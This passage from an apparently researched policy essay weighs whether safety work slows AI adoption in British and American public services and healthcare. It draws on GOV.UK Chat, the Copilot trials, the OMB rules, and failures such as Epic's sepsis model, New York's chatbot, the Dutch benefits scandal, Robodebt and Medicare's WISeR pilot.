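In *The most dangerous trends in health IT*, Dyrda (2026) asked American health technology leaders which trends they considered dangerous. They said AI was outpacing governance, security and staff readiness. HealthLeaders, a trade magazine for hospital executives, likewise describes AI as moving faster than leaders have been able or willing to follow. People with these worries may want to slow adoption, but because of everyday safety rather than worst-case risks.

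The two English studies only covered hospitals that had already decided to install an AI tool, so they would have missed any hospital board that talk about catastrophe had frightened away from AI. But if 93% of American health systems have deployed AI, there can't be many such boards in the United States.

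## Why government services take up AI slowly

Government offices in Britain and the United States now use AI widely, but much of that use is internal. Officials use it to draft documents and search files, which may never affect a person claiming a benefit or applying for a visa. It is hard to say how far AI has spread because many official counts include plans and pilots as well as live services.

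### What the counts include

In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for the British Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies. Its report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), shows that 37% of them had already deployed AI, with 74 uses in total. Most of those bodies had only one or two uses each (Horton, *AI not widely used in government*, 2024), while 70% of all the bodies surveyed were piloting or planning AI.

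Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that all 30 departments in a later survey used AI by 2026, up from 81% a year before. Its exact figures deserve some caution because it is a brief trade article that quotes a public relations firm. The survey also counts a department that only summarises meetings with AI the same as one that processes claims with it.

American agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines these into one list. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries. It covers planned, piloted, live and retired uses, but leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

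| Count | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, autumn 2023 | 74 | Uses that 87 bodies said they had deployed |
| Britain, 2026 | 30 of 30 | Departments that use any AI at all |
| United States, 2025 | 3,611 | Uses at any stage, including plans and retired tools |
| United States, 2025 | 1,818 | Uses deployed or piloted |
| United States, 2025 | More than three quarters | Large agencies that gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees |

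The figure of 1,818 comes from Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that nearly 60% of uses at a known stage are pilots or have not started. About 9% have been retired, so perhaps a third are live.

Even the growth rate of reported AI uses is uncertain. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 the year before. Brookings gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects, and it told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, Brookings' figures show a rise of about 50%. Some agencies also listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI, sometimes several times.

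The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had earlier told 15 agencies to update their inventories. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 1,110, while uses of generative AI rose ninefold. According to Nextgov's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025), 61% of uses supported agencies' own operations. Some reach the public more directly, such as the 17 that support service delivery and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits.

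### Two trials of the same office assistant

Between October and December 2024, 12 British government organisations, including the tax authority, the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Department for Business and Trade also took part, but it evaluated its own pilot separately and reached a much less encouraging conclusion.

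| | Cross-government trial | Business department's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Evidence | 7,115 survey responses, usage data and focus groups | Data from about 300 participants who agreed to its use |
| Time | Staff reported saving 26 minutes a day on average | Small savings on most tasks, but some took longer |
| Productivity | Most users thought theirs would fall without Copilot | No evidence of improvement |

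The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The survey asked staff to choose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work. About a third of licence holders answered, and they may have been the keener users. If those who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes.

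The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* had a similar problem, since about 70% of its participants had volunteered. But it also drew on colleagues without a licence, who had not noticed any improvement in licence holders' productivity. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the largest time savings were in written work. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot.

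Both results can be true. Suppose an official saves 26 minutes on emails and spends them making a presentation that nobody would otherwise have asked for. The official has saved time, but the office has not dealt with any more cases. The evaluation found some of this, with staff taking on extra tasks only because they had Copilot. Work can also shift from one person to another. Participants made slides over seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. If a manager corrects the slides, the person who made them still reports saving time.

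A real gain could also have gone undetected. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, and nobody has a good measure of how much policy advice an official produces. Decisions in an office that handles claims would be easier to count. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) describes a stronger design than a survey of users alone, because it adds a second survey for comparison and analyses the differences statistically. An even better trial would give licences to randomly chosen teams and compare how many claims each team settles correctly.

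The British government estimates that widespread use of AI could save £45 billion a year. According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, such estimates already influence spending and workforce planning, though they often leave out service quality and the cost of introducing the tools. A department that cut its staff by 6% because of the survey could end up with longer queues.

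### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to public service

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. Its development is unusually well documented. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app 32 months later, in March 2026.

When someone asks a question, the software searches GOV.UK for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. One filter blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Each answer links to the official guidance.

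| Stage | Who could use it | Why wider release had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited users, after internal tests | Answers were not accurate enough, and a few contained invented facts |
| From November 2024 | 10,136 users of a web version | Some questions got no answer because of how people phrased them |
| 2025 | 641 users of a test version of the app | The service was checking the changes it had made for the app |
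| 26 March 2026 | All app users, without publicity | Staff wanted to see whether safety measures worked in real use |
| 14 May 2026 | All app users, with an official launch | A version for the website still needed testing |

In the first test, some people dismissed warnings about mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). An error about tax on an official site may therefore do more harm than the same error from an ordinary chatbot. Some GOV.UK pages were also too long for the software to process, so engineers had to find ways to divide them without losing the context.

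The 2024 version of GOV.UK Chat was for people running a business. Experts at the tax authority scored its answers, and staff across government tried to make it misbehave. Even so, the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) warned that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. Many of the answers that fail cover only part of the question, which can still matter if, for example, they omit a benefit the person could have claimed. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it can ask people to clarify what they mean.

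Users were not noticeably happier. Just under 65% were satisfied in 2023 and 64% in the later app test, although only 45 people answered the later survey. Slow answers may be one reason. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and people liked the service better when researchers simulated faster replies. The service could show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but developers would first have to redesign some of the safety filters. Everyday safety measures therefore slow the service, though users found the wait acceptable.

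The team spent most of the 32 months improving the chatbot and checking that it had improved. They replaced the original software, changed the model supplier from OpenAI to Anthropic and rebuilt the search. The AI Security Institute, whose priorities include worst-case risks, helped to test the filters, which stopped all 508 attempts in the two pilots to trick the chatbot into giving harmful answers. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service describes the balance between safety and natural conversation as a continuing tension, but does not say how much time the safety work added.

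It is also unclear what the public lost by waiting, because the service did not compare its first version with ordinary search on GOV.UK. It has since found that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, so people who asked those assistants in the meantime probably got worse answers. But if the service had released its 76% version, about a quarter of the answers given in the government's name would have fallen short.

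The GOV.UK app's chatbot still reaches few people. The app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot was added, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people tried the chatbot in the weeks before its official launch. People without a smartphone can't use it, although the government's launch statement, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, says that helplines will stay open. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental.

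### The causes officials give

The problem that British auditors mention most often is outdated computer systems, which tend to hold data in forms that other software can't easily read. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated. GOV.UK Chat avoided this problem because it only reads public web pages. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot can't yet arrange. To explain why somebody's payment has stopped, an AI tool would have to connect to the system that makes the payments.

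The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* lists poor data, skills gaps and ageing computers as barriers, and adds that departments will have to change how they work. Progress on these has been slow. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), in May 2026 the government moved its deadline for tracking money to repair old systems from January to that autumn. It also postponed an AI purchasing framework from January to September.

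UKAuthority's *Government needs a plan to achieve potential with AI* reports that 70% of British bodies in the 2023 survey named a lack of skills as a barrier. The National Audit Office still considered this lack a significant risk in July 2026. In the United States, fewer than 3% of the federal government's advertisements for technical jobs since 2016 have explicitly mentioned AI. The number that did so reached 318 in 2024, then fell as the Trump administration cut the workforce. Recently hired staff were easier to dismiss, so some of the people recruited to introduce AI probably lost their jobs.

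Agencies without specialists depend more on contractors, who helped develop 72% of the live American uses for which Brookings found details. To buy from them, an agency may have to request money for a tool that will be out of date when the money arrives, because federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the financial year. In Britain, local councils buy much of their own software, so each may have to judge an AI supplier's claims for itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, has warned that a lack of trust could also hinder the use of AI in public services (Allott, 2025, *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*).

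Legal requirements add delays. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an American agency often needs OMB's approval before it surveys the public, which can take six to nine months. Congress passed the law to spare people unnecessary forms, but it can prevent an agency from quickly asking people whether a new AI service helped them. Agencies also need a security assessment before they run new software, and major changes can trigger another. Agencies told GAO that it was hard to comply with federal policies while keeping up with the technology.

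Fear of blame is harder to measure. Federal technologists told Brookings that they needed explicit permission from a supportive manager to experiment, and that White House orders protected them from blame. British officials have received mixed messages about using AI. Only 30% of departments in the 2026 survey had told staff in general to use it. That October, the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026).

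Brookings also suggests that worst-case fears could matter, because people who worry about AI causing human extinction may be less willing to trust a government that says its new automated system will serve them. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, but that figure doesn't show how many fear extinction. They may equally be worried about their jobs or about a computer refusing their claim. None of the evidence shows that fear of extinction delayed a particular government service.

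### Bagley's case against procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks American government has too many procedural rules. In "The Procedure Fetish" (*Michigan Law Review*, 2019), he challenges two reasons lawyers often give for these rules: that they make agencies legitimate in the public's eyes, and that they stop powerful interests from capturing those agencies.

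Bagley accepts that procedure can help with both, but argues that it helps less directly than lawyers assume and can make matters worse. An agency loses public confidence if it takes years to solve a problem. Well-funded groups can also use consultations and lawsuits to delay a decision they dislike more easily than ordinary people can. Bagley therefore wants lawyers to weigh each rule's drawbacks, including the good an agency fails to do while it complies.

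In January 2024, Bagley and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, applied this argument to AI in an article for *The Hill*. They warned that OMB's draft rules for federal agencies were broad enough to burden common, uncontroversial uses of AI, even in mail delivery. The Postal Service has long used software to read handwritten addresses. If an agency had to assess such software in the same way as software that decides who receives a pension, it might keep an older, less accurate version to avoid the work.

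The best argument for procedure is that people usually can't choose another government. A shopper who dislikes a company's chatbot can go elsewhere, but someone whose benefit has been stopped has to deal with the office that stopped it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before stopping welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. An automated system can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, as failures in the Netherlands and Australia showed.

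This defence works well for notice, reasons and appeals, which a claimant can use, but less well for a rule that delays a survey of claimants for nine months. Someone can therefore agree with Ho and Bagley about address-reading software and still want a person to review every decision to stop a benefit. It is hard, though, to write a definition that separates the two uses.

### What changed when the American rules changed

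OMB's final rules, issued in March 2024 under President Biden, required extra precautions for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including testing in real conditions, continued monitoring and ways for people to challenge a decision. Agencies had to list the uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced these categories with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision. It kept testing, monitoring and appeals but dropped the requirement to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable.

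Reported uses of AI tripled from 710 in 2023 to about 2,140 in 2024, then rose by 69%. Growth was therefore faster under the 2024 rules than afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if the rules had greatly slowed adoption. This is a crude test, because agencies also got better at reporting and generative AI was spreading quickly. The rules may still have slowed particular projects.

Most AI uses seem not to have required the extra precautions. Agencies put 16.5% of their uses in categories that did in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025, although the number of such uses rose from 351 to 445. An agency still had to decide which category each use belonged in, so even trivial software may have required some paperwork.

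Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years. Of those listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, including software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the software wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

This test can miss a lot of the software's influence on decisions. An agent may make the final decision about every threat, but if the software puts one at the bottom of the list, the agent may reach it too late. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. That test would catch more of the serious uses, but also more of the trivial ones that worried Ho and Bagley.

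Officials already disagree about the current wording. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that tools were not high-impact if their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled some tools high-impact while noting that their output wasn't the only basis for a decision. A traveller's or visa holder's protection could therefore depend on which agency used the tool.

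Compliance with the newer rules was poor. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about precautions. Some agencies may have done the checks without reporting them. But where an agency put a tool into use without doing the checks, the checks can't have delayed it. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using the tools. Several changed their inventories around that time, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label.

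### Public bodies that want more guidance

British public bodies have few rules or guidelines for many uses of AI. A study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and NICE, the NHS's advisory body on treatments, starts from this problem. The study, published in September and summarised in Latest Health News' *Care and consideration* (2026), examines what NICE would need in order to adopt, evaluate and govern AI ethically. It focuses on tools for NICE's internal work.

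NICE specialises in evaluating evidence, so it is better prepared than most public bodies to judge an AI tool. If it still needs to work out its own approach, a small council with no data scientists is likely to find the task harder. Shared guidance could save both time, especially if it listed ordinary uses that need no special assessment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned that the British government has no good way to tell whether its oversight of AI works (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). A department could start by recording how many faults each check finds and how many weeks it takes. It could then drop a form that takes two months and never finds anything, and keep an appeal process that regularly gets benefits to people who were wrongly refused them.

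## Whether safety work helps or hinders adoption

Some people argue that AI can't spread without safety, and reject the idea that safety slows it down. When the MHRA's commission published its recommendations in September, the University of Cambridge (2026) argued that much of the hoped-for innovation "cannot happen" without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI.

Safety work could help adoption in several ways. Testing can find faults that would have made a tool useless. Clear rules can settle who pays when something goes wrong, which makes buyers less hesitant. Visible safeguards can increase public trust, and preventing scandals can prevent a backlash against later tools. The evidence is good for testing and reasonable for clear rules, but much weaker for trust and backlash.

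### Rules that help a technology spread

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion a "false tradeoff" and give two American examples. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures and records legally valid, which helped people trust digital transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, whose legal position had been uncertain, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

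The ESIGN Act and the 2016 drone rules mainly gave permission. The ESIGN Act didn't require anyone to prove that signature software was safe. Before 2016, American businesses generally needed an individual exemption to fly a drone, so the new rules removed a burden as well as uncertainty. These examples support the case for clear rules, but they don't show that requiring more testing would speed up adoption.

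The closest equivalent in medical AI is liability. Clinicians in the English hospitals worried about it, and it came up shortly before one hospital withdrew from the spinal fracture project. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report* covers two roundtables on liability, one with the technology trade association techUK and one with the Ada Lovelace Institute. A clear rule on liability would let hospitals and suppliers insure against claims, but it could also drive some suppliers away, for example if a small company had to pay for every tumour its software missed.

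### Five systems that failed

The case for testing rests largely on systems that organisations released too early. The table shows that some of the usual examples involved little or none of what people now call AI.

| System | Technology | AI in today's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | A statistical formula fitted to patient records | Only loosely, because the method is old and simple |
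| New York City's business chatbot | Generative AI | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | One tool that detected mistakes and another that learned to score risk | Partly |
| Australia's Robodebt | Arithmetic on income records | No |
| Medicare's approval pilot | AI tools run by private contractors | Yes, although the contractors have disclosed little about them |

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays therefore involved sepsis.

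Epic had let the model learn from doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. A member of the research team, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital could have found the problem by running the model for a few months without showing doctors its alerts and counting how many patients it flagged before their doctors suspected sepsis.

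Epic released a second version in 2022 that dealt with the earlier criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old version. The new version is clearly better, but it still produces roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct alert.

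The failure didn't deter hospitals. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, years after researchers had published its faults. Independent testing probably helped Epic improve the product, but testing helps patients only if their hospital acts on the results.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Reporters tested it a few months later. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and it couldn't give the correct minimum wage.

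City officials could have found these errors in an afternoon by asking a list of questions they already knew the answers to. Experts at the British tax authority scored GOV.UK Chat's answers before its wider release.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online, according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city corrected some answers, added disclaimers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer. Building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and had it taken down in February 2026 to save money.

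Seven weeks later, the British government opened GOV.UK Chat to everyone who used its app. Both projects had begun in 2023. New York reached a public launch about two and a half years faster but ended up with no chatbot. One pair of projects can't prove that taking longer leads to a better result, especially since the British team could use better models by the time it launched.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the New York chatbot as an example of a government losing trust by adopting AI too quickly. They also warn against adopting it too slowly, because people then take their questions about tax and welfare to private chatbots, which are less accountable than a government service.

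### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that for several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 childcare benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. The authority used two separate tools.

One tool detected mistakes in claims. The University of Antwerp describes it as "extremely accurate", but it operated under a law that tolerated no mistakes. The authority demanded an average of €27,500–30,000 per family, refused instalments and often added late fees. The tool would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. To discover the harm, officials would have had to check what happened to the first families who received a demand and ask whether those families had meant to cheat.

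The other tool was a self-learning model that scored claims by risk, so that officials could examine the riskiest ones. According to the AI Incident Database, a disproportionate number of the parents labelled as fraudsters had an immigrant background. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how this can happen even when a model uses apparently neutral information, such as a postal code, which may be closely related to ethnicity.

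Households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest risk scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. Poorer families may also have made up a large share of claimants, so that figure alone doesn't prove bias. Officials could have settled the question by comparing the flagged families with all claimants and checking how many flagged families had broken the rules. The Dutch tax authority stopped using the risk-scoring model after a report by the consultancy KPMG.

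The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021 but had much less effect on the use of algorithms. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the country's privacy regulator thought "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration now lists its algorithms in a public register, but the impact assessment field is blank in some entries for algorithms in use.

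The same authority has also used risk models well. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data-driven selection of tax returns by the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* (2019) found that a fairly simple model for checking VAT refunds raised the share of selected returns with errors from 17% to 34%, which brought in about €60 million a year. If that model selects an honest business, an inspector checks the return and finds nothing wrong, whereas an honest parent who had made a small mistake could lose tens of thousands of euros.

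### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. According to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, it took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, when they had no income. Robodebt averaged their earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the fortnights when they correctly reported earning nothing, so it could produce a debt they didn't owe. Casual workers were especially at risk because their pay varies so much.

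An official could have caught the flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme without understanding AI, using a calculator and payslips from a few casual workers. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that debt notices issued under the scheme were not valid, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that a public inquiry later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", so proper legal advice could also have stopped it.

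The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that automated systems existed before AI and include simple ones that calculate a payment from a formula. Robodebt is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an agency automates a decision and leaves citizens to prove it wrong, though it offers little evidence about the reliability of AI.

iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the Robodebt inquiry made 57 recommendations, including one for a body to monitor automated decisions. The government accepted that idea, along with a legal framework for automation. Yet the University of Technology Sydney (2023) was still describing a "rapid uptake of AI by government" that November.

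### Medicare's approval pilot

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. Its traditional version seldom required doctors to get approval before treating someone. In January 2026 it introduced this requirement in six states for 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections for back pain. In this pilot, called WISeR, private contractors use AI to help assess the requests, and a clinician must review every denial.

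The contractors weren't ready. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for the records and found that the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, had warned officials about a month before the launch that its software was not fully tested. The officials kept the launch date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software worked.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which Medicare's managers complained to four of the six contractors. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no decision letters. Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where approvals took 15–20 days instead of one to three.

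A one-month trial with a few clinics would have revealed the missing letters and the backlog. Officials could also have given the contractors old requests and compared their decisions with those of independent doctors. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a radiologist says he recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the reviewers denied the request, citing numbness. Doctors suspect AI in such cases, but a human reviewer could have made the same mistake. The head of the Oklahoma contractor said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations.

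Software testing would not have fixed the contractors' incentives. They earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay a claim, and they lose it only if the patient wins an appeal. Low scores for quality reduce their pay by just 5–10%, according to the records EFF obtained.

Patients in the six states received 15% fewer spinal injections in the first half of 2026 than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was largest in the first three months. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes the study's lead author as saying that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

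The pilot is still running, but of the five failures it has provoked the clearest threat to later adoption. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR "or any similar program" in traditional Medicare, in Hanson's words. Such a ban could rule out a better-designed successor. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, but the temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance. Americans disliked prior authorization long before AI, and 69% of insured adults call it a burden, so a ban would not reflect opposition to AI alone.

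### How far a scandal spreads

None of the five failures seems to have stopped other organisations from using AI. Hospitals kept buying sepsis models, and the Dutch and Australian governments kept automating. This counts against the argument that one bad release will set the whole field back, though some agencies may have quietly dropped projects because of these scandals, which would be hard to detect.

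Thalidomide had a much wider effect because every new American drug had to pass through a single regulator. Medical AI that counts as a device is in a similar position, so a disaster with one X-ray tool could lead the MHRA or the FDA to delay others. The software in a benefits office usually has no such regulator, so a scandal there is less likely to hold back other agencies, but it's also less likely to make them more careful.

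### What the British public says it wants

*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), published in September, draws on discussion workshops and a large survey. The researchers work with the Health Foundation, a charity that was the research partner of the MHRA's commission on AI.

The workshops had 78 participants and took place in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants cared most about accuracy. They valued speed as a way to reduce waiting, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They wanted stricter rules for diagnosis than for paperwork, and continued monitoring of tools in use. They generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. That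 is a high standard, because many patients see a hurried clinician or can't get an appointment at all.

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff, conducted between July and October 2025. Members of the public were asked which of two statements was more important when using AI in health care.

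| Statement | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules are in place | 71% | Companies get encouragement to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the AI's output | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| People always get health advice from a person | 55% | People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |
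| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain the AI's results | 50% |

These answers show a clear preference for caution, but respondents weren't told how long it would take to gather the evidence or how many patients might suffer in the meantime. Someone could choose evidence over speed and still be angry that a hospital took two years to install a tool.

The survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence that safeguards increase trust. The researchers described six uses of AI and told half the respondents that staff would check its decisions, and the other half that staff would not. Support was markedly lower without the check, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Even with a check, only 50% were happy for AI to choose their treatment, and 35% were not. Respondents were judging imagined situations, so the experiment doesn't show that patients would refuse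 care without the check.

### What people do

*The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) surveyed 2,093 British adults in March 2026. Asked to choose, 76% said AI tools used in patient care should have official approval even if this slows adoption, while 17% would let doctors choose tools freely. But 72% had used a chatbot, and 15% had used one for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Among those who had turned to AI for health advice, a quarter gave long NHS waits as a reason. About one in five had decided against seeing a professional because of something a chatbot told them.

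The same pattern appears worldwide. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, despite years of surveys showing public distrust of AI. Such wide use would be hard to explain if people had to trust AI before using it. Safety work may have contributed to this use less visibly, since some of the training that makes models safer also makes them more useful.

It is reasonable for people to want more protection when a hospital uses AI to read their scan than when they ask a chatbot about a rash. Someone who asks a chatbot has chosen to do so and can ignore the answer, while a hospital patient usually hasn't chosen the AI and can't judge its result.

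That leaves a narrower version of the trust argument, that hospitals and public agencies need public trust even if chatbot companies don't. So far they have adopted AI without much public trust. The King's College London survey found the public evenly split on clinical use of AI in the NHS, with 37% in favour and 38% against, yet by July 2026, after long delays, 64 NHS trusts in the chest-imaging programme were using it. In the Health Foundation survey, 80% of NHS staff supported AI in patient care, compared with 54% of the public, and staff have more influence over whether a hospital uses a tool.

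Distrust could still slow adoption if patients gained a formal right to opt out of AI. Between 58% and 63% of people in the King's College London survey wanted advance notice of common NHS uses of AI and the right to opt out. If many patients opted out, a hospital would have to run its old process alongside the new one.

Experience with chatbots may build trust, as safeguards do. Of the 171 people who said a health professional had used a chatbot in their consultation, 54% were comfortable with it, while 24% of everyone else thought they would be. But the group of 171 is small, and professionals may have been more willing to use a chatbot openly with patients who seemed relaxed about it.

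### When safety work speeds adoption

Safety work is most likely to speed adoption when it removes errors that users would otherwise encounter. A nurse who gets seven false alarms for every real case of sepsis will soon start ignoring the alarms, and a shopkeeper who gets one wrong answer about the minimum wage may not ask again. This work also improves quality, so it would be worth doing even if no regulator required it.

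It also helps if one organisation can do the work and others can rely on it, instead of repeating it as the NHS trusts did. Hospitals can share a supplier's security checks and evidence about the model's general weaknesses, but each still has to set its own alert threshold. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms if they had used Michigan's.

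The amount of checking should also fit the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it may be a mistake to label a whole field, such as benefits decisions, as high-risk. Software that reads scanned forms and software that refuses claims both fall in that field, but a misread form does far less damage if a caseworker will see it anyway. Uniform rules make an agency spend as much time checking the form-reading software as the software that refuses claims.

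They give two other examples of rules that could get in the way. Some laws divide decisions into those that are fully automated and those that aren't. An agency that lets software decide routine cases but has people inspect a sample every day might then face the same burden as one with no oversight, and would have little reason to keep inspecting. Other rules could make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for risks wherever people use it. The developer can't know all of those uses, so the hospital or agency is better able to manage the risks.

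Safety work can also slow adoption for no benefit when it guards against a danger the tool doesn't pose, such as when a hospital checks whether its X-ray software could help someone make a bioweapon.

### Where worst-case safety falls

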